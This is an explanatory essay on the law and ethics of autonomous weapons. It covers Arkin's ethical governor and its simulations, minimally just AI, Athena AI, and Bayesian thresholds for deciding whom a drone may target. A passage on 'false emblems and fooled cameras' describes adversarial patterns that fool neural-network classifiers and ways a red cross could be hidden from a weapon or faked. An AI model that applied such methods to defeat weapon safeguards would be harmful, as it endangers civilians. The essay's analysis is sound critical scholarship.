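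McMahan's two gaps also affect weapon design differently. Designers who think the law is too permissive can add restrictions to a weapon without breaking the law. If they think the law is too strict, they cannot lawfully give the weapon looser rules, and the danger of abuse is a good reason not to try.

### The freedom to hold back

In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), the legal scholars Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky object even to autonomous weapons that obey every rule. They assume for the sake of argument that such weapons could follow the laws of war as well as soldiers do, or better. The law allows soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never obliges them to, so a soldier may hold fire out of pity, on principle or for no reason he could explain. A weapon built to attack whatever it lawfully can would not hold back in this way. Armies that now use only some of the force the law permits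 might, with such weapons, use all of it, all the time, against every legitimate target.

Shany and Shereshevsky start from Walzer's accounts of soldiers who were reluctant to shoot. They also cite Christof Heyns, formerly the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, who feared that autonomous weapons would eliminate the moments when a soldier thinks "it's lawful, but it's awful". Some writers say that machines lack compassion. Shany and Shereshevsky sympathize with this view but do not rely on it, because soldiers also bring anger and cruelty to the battlefield. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, whom they quote, insists that a fair comparison must count every soldier who feels no compassion and deliberately kills a civilian.

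They base their objection instead on a person's ability to choose. A soldier who makes the final decision can refuse to shoot, and the enemy in his sights can hope that he will. They argue that once a weapon is acting without human control, the outcome is fixed. They object less to software that only recommends targets, because an officer can still reject its advice, even if he nearly always accepts it.

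Programmed restraint could answer their complaint about the amount of force. Commanders already issue rules of engagement that are stricter than the law, and Arkin designed his ethical governor to enforce these as well as the law. A designer could make holding fire the default, require each strike to serve a stated purpose of the mission, and forbid attacks on soldiers who are asleep or undressed. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that their argument would be weaker against a weapon that showed restraint as people do. But they see few signs that any state plans to build one, and warn that a machine that copied soldiers might also copy their fear and desire for revenge. The main obstacle is probably that an army buying a drone to kill enemy soldiers has little reason to pay extra for one that spares some of them.

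Programming a weapon to spare people in certain cases would not restore the freedom to decide on the spot, because the weapon would be following rules written in advance. Orwell held fire partly because the enemy soldier was holding up his trousers as he ran, a detail no designer would have specified. A model trained on many examples of restraint might also hold fire in cases that nobody had listed, but its designers could not be sure which ones.

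The value of this freedom is less clear. Shany and Shereshevsky say that even a whim counts. If so, a drone that spared one target in twenty at random would leave the future open and give everyone below it some hope, but it would be a poor substitute for a person like Orwell. They could reply that only a person's choice counts. In that case, what matters is the choice rather than the unpredictability, and much ordinary warfare already lacks a choice about whether to spare someone the attacker can see. A gunner who shells a trench from fifteen kilometres away never sees the men in it. He can refuse to fire, but an officer can also refuse to launch a drone. Human choice also did not save the bathing German in Graves's story, because a sergeant took the shot.

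The argument is therefore strongest against weapons that search a wide area for hours, since the person who launches one knows very little about whom it will kill. It has less force against a weapon that hits a chosen trench a minute after launch. Shany and Shereshevsky would still allow a state to use an autonomous weapon if it improved compliance with the law enough to make up for the lost choice, and they think the state should have to show this in a weapons review.

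### Whose version of the law?

The 196 ratifications make the agreement between states look broader than it is. The 1949 conventions mainly protect hospitals, medical staff, and people who are wounded or already in the enemy's hands. Most of the detailed rules on choosing targets are in Additional Protocol I, which 175 states had ratified by June 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. These states include several of the world's leading drone makers. Customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and regard it as law, fills much of the gap. For example, the United States and Israel accept distinction and proportionality. States disagree mostly about what these rules mean in difficult cases.

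States that join the protocol can also add conditions. The entry for *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists dozens of states that made reservations or declarations. Many of these change little. In its declaration, kept in a collection by the UN agency WIPO, Algeria interprets "everything feasible" as what is feasible with the information and means available at the time. On that reading, an army whose drone has a good thermal camera must do more to check for civilians than an army without one.

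Britain's reservation matters more. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it claimed the right to answer serious and deliberate attacks on its civilians with measures the protocol otherwise forbids, to make the enemy stop. This is close to Mavrodes's view that civilian immunity is a convention that binds each side only as long as the other keeps it. A British drone and one from a state without such a reservation might therefore lawfully follow different rules after the same enemy attack.

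States also disagree about when a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting. The Red Cross's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009) gives the example of a person who farms by day and fights by night. Under its approach, a member of an armed group can be attacked for as long as he has a "continuous combat function", meaning that his lasting role is to fight. A civilian without such a role loses protection only during each hostile act. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, contrasts this with the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, under which attackers consider the circumstances as a whole.

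Suppose that a drone recognises a man who has laid several roadside bombs for pay and is now ploughing a field. The Red Cross's guidance treats him as a civilian today unless fighting has become his lasting role. The American manual denies "revolving door" protection to people who fight repeatedly, so his record could make him a target even while he is ploughing. The Red Cross's guidance does not bind any state, and the experts who helped to prepare it took part in a personal capacity. The military lawyer Michael Schmitt calls it valuable but argues that it repeatedly favours humanity over military necessity, and he predicted that states would therefore resist it.

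Human shields cause a similar dispute. Protocol I forbids armies to hide behind civilians, but if the enemy does so anyway, the attacker keeps all its duties towards those civilians. On the usual humanitarian reading, people forced to act as shields count fully when an attacker judges proportionality. Britain's military manual, however, lets a commander take the enemy's misconduct into account. Volunteers cause more disagreement. The Red Cross's guidance treats them as taking a direct part in hostilities only if they physically get in the way, for instance by blocking a bridge against advancing troops. Israel's Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that people who shield a terrorist organisation voluntarily, out of support for it, are taking a direct part. Under the court's test, the status of a family standing on the roof of an arms depot depends on why they are there, which a drone's camera cannot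 show.

Allies who share a weapon could avoid most of these conflicts by giving it the strictest version of each rule, because a state does not break the laws of war by forgoing attacks that they permit. But they would have to give up some targets that one of the allies regards as lawful and important.

### Where the treaties are silent

No treaty written specifically for autonomous weapons is in force. The traditional answer to such gaps is the Martens clause, named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899. Versions of it appear in the Hague Convention of 1907 and in Additional Protocol I. When no treaty covers a case, the clause keeps people under the protection of custom, "the laws of humanity, and the dictates of the public conscience". It is mainly used to rebut the argument that an army may do whatever no treaty forbids, and lawyers disagree about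 whether it can do more.

Shany and Shereshevsky think the clause could support a requirement that a human be able to intervene in each attack, if the freedom to hold back is part of humanity in war. They see two dangers in this argument. The first is that states may ignore duties that lawyers derive from general principles. In its guidance on direct participation, the Red Cross used humanity and necessity to argue that attackers must use the least harmful means, even against legitimate targets, and influential states and commentators rejected that argument. The second is that if one side's lawyers read humanity broadly, the other side's will read military necessity broadly too, perhaps to justify attacks on a militant group's finances or a refusal to let relief supplies through.

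Shany and Shereshevsky think human rights law may give firmer support, because it deals more directly with dignity and personal autonomy. In 2019 the UN's Human Rights Committee said that states should not put weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" into operation until they had established that using them was consistent with the right to life. According to Shany and Shereshevsky, the Committee recommended that states assess the weapons' effect on human rights, much as they would in a weapons review, and left the outcome open.

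Designers could not turn the Martens clause into a rule for software, because it appeals to the public conscience and there is no agreed way to measure that. The clause gives officials a reason to question a weapon before they field it, but it does not specify whom the weapon should spare.

Shany and Shereshevsky would prefer new treaty rules written for these weapons. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report of the UN weapons conference in November 2026. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding what it would contain or whether it would be binding.

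## How have the laws of war been written as rules for a machine?

Engineers have worked on coding the existing laws of war without a new treaty. In 2009 Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan of the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype of the ethical governor, the component that checks a weapon's proposed attacks against coded rules, and ran it in simulations with funding from the US Army. They tried to cover most of an attacker's legal duties, including judging how much harm to civilians is excessive. In 2018 Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott, two researchers in Australia, proposed a much narrower system called *minimally just AI*, which would only stop a weapon from hitting a short list of protected things.

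Arkin tried this because of how human soldiers behave. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* cites a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office in which about 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported hitting civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. In the same survey, 17% agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. A robot does not need to shoot first to protect itself, and it does not seek revenge for dead friends. Arkin expects machines to behave better than people, though not perfectly, and calls the first steps "very preliminary". The design assumes that sensors will one day reliably distinguish combatants from civilians, which his team admitted was beyond the technology of the time in most situations.

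### Step by step through the governor

Arkin's governor is named after the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, define its job formally. If ρ is a lethal action that the drone proposes and U is the set of unethical lethal actions, the governor may let ρ through only if ρ ∉ U. Otherwise it must replace ρ with an acceptable alternative or with the null action, ∅ (doing nothing). Nobody could list every member of U in advance, so the governor has to use rules to determine whether a given action belongs to it.

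The governor first turns evidence into statements that are either true or false. The drone's recognition software gives each object a class, such as combatant, and a measure of certainty. Planners set the certainty threshold before the mission. Each time the drone proposes an action, the governor combines this information with maps and mission data to write a new list of statements, for example that the target is close to a medical facility or inside the *kill zone*, the area where the orders allow attacks. Once a target has passed the threshold, the governor does not use the remaining doubt in its reasoning, so it treats a target that barely qualifies the same as an unmistakable one.

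Each rule is a record with a type (prohibition or obligation), an origin in law or orders, a plain description for the commander, a switch that turns it on or off, and a logical condition. The rule on cultural property, for example, has the condition "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark", so the prohibition applies when both statements are true. Prohibitions from the laws of war are stored in long-term memory and stay the same between missions. Changing them requires two-key permission. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission, which include obligations as well as prohibitions.

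The governor then makes its checks in a fixed order:

1. A human has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and the attack serves a military need.
2. The drone has identified the target with enough certainty.
3. No prohibition applies.
4. At least one obligation to attack applies.
5. There is a way of attacking that keeps the harm to civilians within the limit for that target.

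Leaving out the human authorisation, the weapon may fire only if

D ∧ ¬(f₁ ∨ f₂ ∨ …) ∧ (o₁ ∨ o₂ ∨ …) ∧ H

where D means that the identification is good enough, each f is the condition of a prohibition, each o is the condition of an obligation, and H means that the harm is acceptable. A single prohibition is enough to stop an attack. If it applies because the target has surrendered or is wounded, the drone tells friendly forces to take him prisoner. After other refusals it reports which rule stopped it and carries on with the mission.

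The fourth check goes beyond the law, which does not oblige soldiers to attack every legitimate target. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan insist on it in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* because it forces someone to write down in advance what the weapon must destroy, and to answer for that. It also makes holding fire the default, which should please critics such as Shany and Shereshevsky, who fear weapons that use every permission the law gives. But if a commander enters an obligation to attack all enemy soldiers, the default will rarely apply.

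### Why the order of the checks matters

Philosophers can express rules like these formally in *deontic logic*, the logic of obligation and permission. It adds an operator O to ordinary logic, where O(p) means that p is obligatory. Forbidding p means making it obligatory not to do p, or O(¬p). An action is permissible if it is not forbidden, or ¬O(¬p). In the standard version of this logic, O(p) and O(¬p) cannot both be true. But a drone's orders may oblige it to destroy every convoy, while the law forbids damage to hospitals. If a convoy parks against a hospital wall, the two rules contradict each other, and the standard logic offers no way to choose between them.

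The governor avoids the problem by checking prohibitions first, so that they always take precedence. The team's diagrams label this part "Deontic Logic", but the prototype used only ordinary logic to find out which conditions were true, and enforced the precedence through the order of the checks. Arkin and colleagues think ordinary logic is enough for war because the laws and the rules of engagement are fairly clear about what is required and forbidden. They would keep deontic logic for settings such as healthcare.

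This is too optimistic about the law. States disagree about who is a lawful target, as the case of the man who lays bombs for pay and then ploughs his field showed. A programmer cannot write the condition until someone has chosen one reading of the law, and logic cannot settle which reading to choose.

### How much harm is acceptable

The fifth check searches for an acceptable weapon and release position. The governor starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries every release position from which that weapon would do so. It discards positions that would break a prohibition, estimates the "carnage" (casualties and damaged buildings) for each of the others, and keeps the one with the lowest figure. If that figure is still too high for the target, the governor repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the drone holds fire.

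What counts as too high comes from a table that matches five levels of military necessity to four levels of collateral damage:

| Military necessity | No damage | Low damage | Medium damage | High damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| 4 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
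| 5 (highest) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Arkin's team call these values purely hypothetical, so they shouldn't be read as a proposal for real missions. The table assumes that harm and military advantage can be compared, but whether they can is a hard question. Levels 3 and 4 have identical limits, so the software could treat them as one. Level 5 has no limit, so the harm check can't stop a strike however many civilians it would kill. The law has no such exception, because an attack on even the most valuable target can cause excessive harm.

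The first published version of the algorithm contains an error. According to the accompanying text, a failed search for an acceptable strike blocks the attack, but the algorithm has no step for this, and the line after the search is an instruction to engage the target. A programmer who followed it literally would have built a weapon that fired even when every option was too harmful. The later version by Arkin and colleagues adds the missing step.

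### The funeral and the convoy

The team tested the governor on a simulated drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. The underlying software proposed attacking every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor.

In the first simulation, enemy soldiers have gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. Arkin and colleagues took the case from a September 2006 Associated Press report that American forces had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The drone identifies the soldiers and proposes to attack. The governor lists the statements that are true, including that the target is close to a cultural landmark. That statement triggers the prohibition protecting cultural property, so the governor blocks the strike and reports the reason to the commander.

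The simulated drone does what the American forces did, but only because someone had classed cemeteries as cultural landmarks. If the same men had held the funeral in an open field, none of the prohibitions the team describes would have applied, and the governor would have moved on to its next check. The coded rule is also broader than the law it comes from, which protects cultural property from attack. The code protects anyone standing within a certain distance of that property, and a programmer had to choose the distance.

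The second simulation involves the convoy near the hospital, the apartment building and the taxi. The obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" applies to the convoy itself, and no prohibition does. The targets in this area have a military necessity of 2, so the table allows low collateral damage. The governor begins its search with the GBU-12. It rejects one release position because the blast would damage the hospital, which breaks a prohibition. It rejects others because the blast would damage the crowded apartment building, and that harm would be too great for such a target. It eventually permits a strike from a position that spares both buildings, though the people in the taxi may die.

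The governor found only the least harmful place to drop that bomb, though the team present this as minimising civilian casualties. Because the bomb passed the test, the search ended before it reached the missiles, which were a less harmful way to attack the convoy. In the team's invented figures, a GBU-12 bomb has a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and can harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away, while a Hellfire missile has a 20% chance and can harm them up to 20 feet away. If the four Hellfires succeed or fail independently, firing all of them would give a 59% chance of destroying the convoy (1 − 0.8⁴), with far less danger to the taxi.

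Arkin's team say that they follow Walzer's principle of double intention. Settling for 59% instead of 90% would be the kind of sacrifice that attackers should accept under this principle. The program never makes this trade, because it accepts any harm below the limit. It also searches over weapons, aim and release positions but not time, so the drone cannot wait ten minutes in case the taxi drives away, although the legal duty to take precautions could require this.

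### Two moral theories in one program

A prohibition in the governor is absolute. No military advantage can outweigh the rule about the hospital, and this resembles a theory of rights. Within those limits, the search adds up casualties and damage and looks for the lowest total. Arkin and colleagues describe the prohibitions as deontological and the search as utilitarian. The design therefore already combines moral theories by ranking them, with rights first and the count of harm deciding among the options that remain.

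The ranking matters less than what the designers put in each part. A separate prohibition protects the hospital, but the families in the apartment building are safe only as long as the table sets a low limit. At level 5 the governor would still protect the hospital, but it could permit a strike that destroyed the apartment building. A defender of rights would object that the families have as strong a claim to life as the patients. The law doesn't draw the program's line either. It forbids attacks on both buildings and judges incidental damage to either one by proportionality. The designers had to choose which protections would be absolute, and they didn't derive that choice from either moral theory.

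### Guilt and signatures

Arkin's team designed two components to work alongside the governor. One, the *ethical adaptor*, compares the damage from each strike with what the governor had predicted. If the damage is clearly worse, the adaptor adds to a number called guilt, which can only rise during a mission. As the number passes a series of thresholds, the adaptor switches off the drone's weapons, the most destructive first. At the maximum, the drone can no longer fire, though it can still fly reconnaissance. Arkin and colleagues stress that the robot feels nothing; "guilt" is only a variable that changes its behaviour.

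In their example, a drone drops a GBU bomb after predicting no harm to civilians. Ground troops then report two dead civilians, and the drone detects a badly damaged building. The adaptor calculates

guilt = 0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

The first term counts the civilians killed, the second the error in predicting civilian casualties, and the third the error in predicting damage to buildings. The factor of 0.75 applies to a mission of medium importance. The score disables the bombs, so the drone attacks its next target with a Hellfire missile. The strike kills more civilians than predicted, guilt reaches its maximum of 100, and all the weapons shut down.

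The team say the numbers are arbitrary placeholders, but they illustrate what the formula can express. The two deaths contribute only 1.5 points, and nearly all the rest comes from the wrong prediction. A single casualty among friendly troops has infinite weight and disarms the drone at once. The factor falls to 0.5 on the most important missions, so the same civilian deaths produce less guilt when the army places more value on the target. The adaptor acts only after people have died and someone has found and counted them. The team also planned a review after each mission that could add new prohibitions, but did not build it.

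The *responsibility advisor* is a program for the people who send the weapon on missions. Before a mission, the operator logs in with a military ID and the date of their last training, picks a mission that a superior has approved, and reads the mission's obligations one at a time, ticking a box for each. The program shows real cases in which similar orders raised ethical problems. It then lists any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator types their name to accept responsibility.

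The advisor also handles overrides. Walzer thought that leaders might break the laws of war when catastrophe is imminent, and Arkin and colleagues leave room for this, though only for humans. One operator can stop an attack, but two people must agree before the weapon can fire against the governor's verdict, and the system immediately reports them to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues add that it might be wiser to leave out the option to fire against the verdict.

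The team combine the two decisions with an "exclusive or", which is a flaw because an override then reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose the governor permits a strike, and the operator sees a child and cancels it. A second later the sensors detect the child too, and the governor withdraws its permission. If the operator's override is still active, it now reverses the refusal and permits the strike. The two-person rule might catch this, but a safer design would have a stop command that no later change could undo.

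The team built only part of the advisor. In their feasibility test, an experimenter played an inexperienced user and confirmed that the program displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. The test could not show whether soldiers who used the advisor would obey the law more often, and the team left that to later experiments.

### A weapon that only refuses

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, regard Arkin's governor as the most advanced attempt at what they call maximally just AI, a machine that works out everything it may and must do. They think this is too hard and want a weapon that recognises only a few things it must not do. A human chooses the target in the usual way and gives it to the weapon. As the weapon approaches, it uses its own sensor to check for anything protected that the planners did not expect, such as a red cross, a protected site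 or a person surrendering. If it finds one, it abandons the attack and follows a failsafe instruction. In *AI in Weapons*, a conference version of the proposal, Scholz and Galliott suggest that the weapon could also recognise people who are *hors de combat*, and accept that some of these things are much harder to recognise than others.

Their main moral argument is that such a component can only cancel attacks, so it cannot send a weapon anywhere that a human had not already sent it. A governor that weighs harm against necessity, by contrast, may miscalculate and approve a strike that it should have blocked. The argument is largely right, with two exceptions. Planners may check attacks less carefully if they trust the weapon to catch their mistakes, and a missile that turns away from a hospital may cause harm where it lands instead.

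Galliott and Scholz also present the proposal as "hedging one's bets". They answer the objection that engineers should work on a full ethical machine by saying that nobody can count on AI soon being good enough for one. Neural networks do well on narrow tasks, but they are hard to explain and risky in open settings such as roads and battlefields. The computers might never be small or cheap enough for disposable weapons. Officers who leave moral decisions to a machine may also lose the skill of making them, and would be helpless if it failed. An army that adopts the minimal version gets some of the benefit now and loses little if the full machine arrives later.

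The point about computers is out of date. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *Eyes at the Edge*, Stephen Bornstein, co-founder of the Australian company Athena AI, says that his software used to process one frame of 720p video per second and now processes five frames of much sharper 4K video on hardware of the same size. The worry about explaining neural networks still stands, but it also counts against minimally just AI, because the learned model that decides whether there is a red cross in the picture is hard to explain, even if the rule "do not strike a red cross" is easy to read.

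The hedge works better between moral theories than between technologies, although Galliott and Scholz do not make this argument. Walzer, McMahan and most consequentialists would want a missile to turn away from a field hospital that the planners had overlooked. A designer can add that safeguard without knowing which of them is right. They disagree about munitions workers, conscripts and how much harm a military advantage can justify, but minimally just AI does not address those questions.

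### False emblems and fooled cameras

Galliott and Scholz raise several objections themselves. One is that an enemy could paint a red cross on an ammunition truck, a form of perfidy that Additional Protocol I forbids. They answer that an emblem is conspicuous, so surveillance would pick up a new one, and planners could check it with the Red Cross. The weapon also reacts only to protected things the planners did not expect, so once the planners had established that the emblem was false, they could still attack the truck.

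This answers the objection but weakens the protection. A commander who wanted to bomb a real hospital could list its emblem as expected, and the weapon would not block the attack. Minimally just AI therefore guards against mistakes far better than against crimes, for which it only provides a log for investigators.

An enemy could also fool the camera. Researchers had put patterns that looked like ordinary wear on a stop sign and made a neural network classify it as a speed limit sign. Someone might use the same method to hide a real red cross from a weapon, or to paint one that only the weapon could detect. Galliott and Scholz cite a second team, which tested the same signs on a *detector*, a network that first has to find the sign in a wider scene. The detector identified all of them correctly. The first team had cropped the pictures perfectly by hand, which a weapon in flight cannot do.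 Galliott and Scholz admit that the question needs more research, and propose that states share their code and images so that engineers everywhere can test them, though sharing would also help attackers practise. Eight years later, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) still lists doctored stop signs among the known weaknesses of such systems.

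Their reply about damaged sensors is the weakest. They argue that a target that shoots at the weapon and disables its sensors is not behaving like something humanitarian, so the weapon need not look for protected things. But a gunner may be defending himself next to a clinic that has not fired at anyone and that the weapon can no longer detect.

The largest objection is that the weapon would have no rule against harms outside its list of refusals. Over the convoy, it would turn away if it saw the hospital's emblem in the area it was about to hit, but it would have no rule about the taxi or the apartment building. Galliott and Scholz hope to prevent accidents such as a bomb hitting a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses it. The train carries no protected emblem and nobody on it is surrendering, so the refusals they list would not save it unless someone added passenger trains.

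They answer that humans will judge the rest through normal military targeting. That works for a guided missile whose target an officer has already examined, but not for an autonomous weapon, which selects its own targets, because no officer has weighed the harm to the people around the target it selects. Nothing in the reports of the Zaporizhzhia attack suggests that there was a red cross at the petrol station, so the drone would probably have killed the same three people even with minimally just AI.

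### What engineers have built since

Arkin's team tested the governor and the adaptor only in simulation, and no armed force is known to have fielded either. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) describes a later project on how robots can reconcile the different answers that ethical frameworks give. That project dealt with robots that interact with people and did not cover weapons.

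An altered form of minimally just AI has come closer to use. Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022), in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, report that the Athena AI project built on Galliott and Scholz's idea from its start in 2018. Scholz and Bornstein are both authors of the paper, so this is the developers' own account. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers worked through difficult scenarios from a former military legal officer and wrote a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team review every six months. The software looks for protected symbols, noncombatants, and signs of surrender or injury. When it finds one, it warns a human operator that the person or object is not a lawful target, but it does not stop the weapon.

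With Athena, the protection depends on the operator, who can ignore its advice, whereas Galliott and Scholz wanted the missile itself to refuse. Athena's makers and partners also sell it as a way to act faster. Skyborne (2023), which was developing Athena for an armed drone light enough for a soldier to carry, promised operators a shorter time between sensing a target and acting on it. In March 2025 the video company SightLine bought Athena AI, and Unmanned Systems Technology's *SightLine Acquires AI-Enabled Computer Vision Specialist* (2025) lists fire control among the software's uses.

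Bornstein told Inside Unmanned Systems that Athena makes a "wave-off" possible if a civilian enters the strike radius, which is close to the original idea. He gave no example of a weapon that had used it, and said a human must still authorise each attack. He also said that Australia's defence science agency had tested Athena in an exercise with the specialists who direct air strikes, and that Athena had made their decisions faster and more lawful, but he gave no figures.

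A more detailed test found no benefit. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed officer cadets video clips of a person approaching a friendly soldier and asked them to shoot or hold fire. Some clips had labels that imitated Athena's, and some of those labels were wrong. Among 54 cadets who saw clear clips, the labels had no significant effect on whether they decided correctly. The researchers thought the clips might have been too easy to judge, so they blurred them for another 27 cadets. Correct decisions fell from 78% to 69%, but the labels still made no significant difference.

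Half of the labels in the full set of clips were wrong, so the cadets had good reason to ignore them, and many said they stopped trusting the system after its first mistake. They also had about 20 seconds per clip, far longer than a soldier may get. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction. It also did not test labels for protected emblems, the feature that matters most for minimally just AI. The labels marked only people and the things they carried, such as guns and phones, although Boshuijzen-van Burken had told Riotact (2023) that vision software of this kind can detect the red cross and red crescent.

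## Can doubt and proportionality be turned into numbers?

Arkin's governor needs two numbers: how likely it must be that a person is a combatant before the weapon can attack, and how many civilian deaths a target can justify. The law sets neither number and leaves both questions to human judgement, but a weapon that attacks without a human needs a value for each, whether a programmer sets it or a model learns it from examples.

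### How much doubt is too much?

Additional Protocol I gives no percentage for its presumption that a person is a civilian "in case of doubt", or for its similar rule on houses, schools and places of worship. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, point out that armies have always attacked some targets despite some doubt, so the rule cannot mean that any doubt forbids an attack. Some of the diplomats who drafted the rule wanted amendments to make it sharper and easier for soldiers to understand, but the conference rejected them.

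The US military manual of 2015 denied that customary law contained any such presumption, but the 2023 revision accepted one. In *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023), Michael Schmitt welcomed the change but noted that American commanders may attack despite some doubt if they act in good faith and take feasible steps to check. Armies have set the threshold for doubt in words rather than numbers. American troops in Iraq carried a card that required "reasonable certainty", US counterterrorism strikes have required "near certainty", and Britain's manual refers to "substantial doubt".

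Schmitt thinks the certainty an attacker needs depends on the circumstances, so a single threshold is the wrong model. In his view, "the greater the value of a target, the more uncertainty may be countenanced". He and Schauss wrote formulas to show how the factors interact, but declined to say how much certainty is enough.

### What a 95% accurate classifier gets wrong

Suppose a drone watches 100 people, of whom 10 are combatants, and its software classifies 95% of each group correctly. On average, it flags 9.5 of the 10 combatants and 5% of the 90 civilians, which is 4.5 people. Of the 14 people flagged, about 68% are combatants and 32% are civilians, even though the software is 95% accurate.

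This happens because civilians outnumber combatants by nine to one, so a low error rate among them still produces many false alarms. If *a* is the accuracy for both groups and *b* is the share of combatants, Bayes' theorem gives

P(combatant, if flagged) = ab / [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]

Where half the people are combatants, 95% of those the same software flags are combatants, but in a village with one combatant per hundred people, 16% are.

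A second look would raise the 68% to about 98%, but only if its errors were independent of the first look's errors. Another frame from the same camera will probably repeat the mistake, because a shovel that looked like a rifle will still look like one a moment later. Circling to a different angle is more useful, and it is also the kind of effort that double intention requires.

The 95% also depends on the conditions in which the weapon is used, not only on the software. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* compares it to the reliability of a rifle, which may jam more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and less often if a trained marine looks after it. Snow glare or thick foliage can similarly make a weapon's sensors work less well. Mission planners would therefore need an accuracy figure for the place where they mean to use the weapon, and an estimate of how many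 of the people there are combatants.

### The exchange rate behind a threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the person in view is a combatant. If the drone fires, there is a probability of 1 − p that it wrongly kills a civilian. If it holds fire, there is a probability of *p* that it lets a combatant go. Call the badness of these two mistakes K and M. Firing has the lower expected badness when

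(1 − p) × K < p × M, or p > K / (K + M)

If a wrongful killing is nine times as bad as a missed combatant, the threshold is 90%. The drone in the example should then not fire at people just because its software has flagged them. To reach 90% in that crowd from a single look, the software would have to be about 98.8% accurate.

The formula can also be used to work out how bad a given threshold implies a wrongful killing is, compared with missing a combatant. A threshold of 99% implies that it is 99 times as bad, and a threshold of 50% implies that the two are equally bad. A commander who orders the drone to attack everyone it flags has accepted a threshold of 68%, and so treats killing a civilian as about twice as bad as missing a combatant, perhaps without realising it.

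Schmitt's view fits this formula easily. If missing a senior commander is three times as bad as missing an ordinary soldier, the ratio falls from nine to three and the threshold from 90% to 75%. A civilian who looks like a senior commander then gets less protection than one who looks like an ordinary soldier, which is an uncomfortable result.

A consequentialist could accept that, but a defender of rights would object that the formula lets the benefit of stopping enough combatants outweigh the death of one civilian, who has done nothing to lose his right to life and gets nothing in return. McMahan holds that looking like someone who is liable to attack does not make a person liable.

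A defender of rights cannot demand certainty, though, because then nobody could fight at all. They also need a threshold of confidence, but would set it by asking how great a risk of mistaken death an army may impose on an innocent person. That threshold would not fall if the suspected target were more valuable.

Either way, a machine repeats the choice many times. If a fleet of drones fires a thousand times at people who are each 90% likely to be combatants, it will kill about 100 civilians. Kate Devitt expects regulators to require far more competence from an autonomous weapon than from a soldier, because one flaw in the software could appear in thousands of copies.

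### Acting on belief and acting on knowledge

Devitt, an Australian philosopher, has proposed that such a weapon handle doubt using *credences*, degrees of belief from 0 to 1 that it would revise as evidence came in. A robot vehicle can plan a route this way, acting on what is probably true. Devitt would let a drone use credences to navigate and interpret its camera feed, but would require "reflective knowledge" and appropriate human input before it used lethal force.

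The term comes from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, who compares a belief to an archer's shot. A shot can hit the target through skill or a lucky gust of wind, and only a belief that is true through skill counts as knowledge. Reflective knowledge also requires understanding how the belief came about. Devitt imagines a drone that normally confirms a target with its own camera, a human operator and other intelligence. If it loses communications, the camera may still identify the target correctly, but the drone may have to withdraw because it can no longer justify the belief in the usual way.

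This is better than a bare threshold because it takes account of where the probability came from, but it still requires a number. Devitt suggests that a hierarchy of Bayesian models, in which higher levels constrain lower ones, might one day amount to reflective knowledge. But the highest level would still produce a probability, and someone would have to decide how high it must be. Devitt leaves open how competent a weapon must be before anyone releases it into combat. The proposal also concerns only factual uncertainty. If a drone had already established that there were two civilians in the taxi, the proposal would not help determine whether killing them was permissible.

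### Lives against military advantage

That decision falls under proportionality, which compares two things that have no common unit. Planners can count expected deaths, but military value has no agreed figure. The advantage of destroying a headquarters consists of confused orders, delayed attacks and perhaps an earlier end to the war. The political scientist Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, describes the problem as a missing "coefficient", the number that would convert military value into permitted civilian deaths. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be," he says.

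People can still compare things that have no common unit. Nearly everyone would agree that killing 200 civilians to destroy one parked truck is excessive, and that a small risk to one civilian is acceptable to stop a major attack. Most real cases fall between these extremes and are harder to judge.

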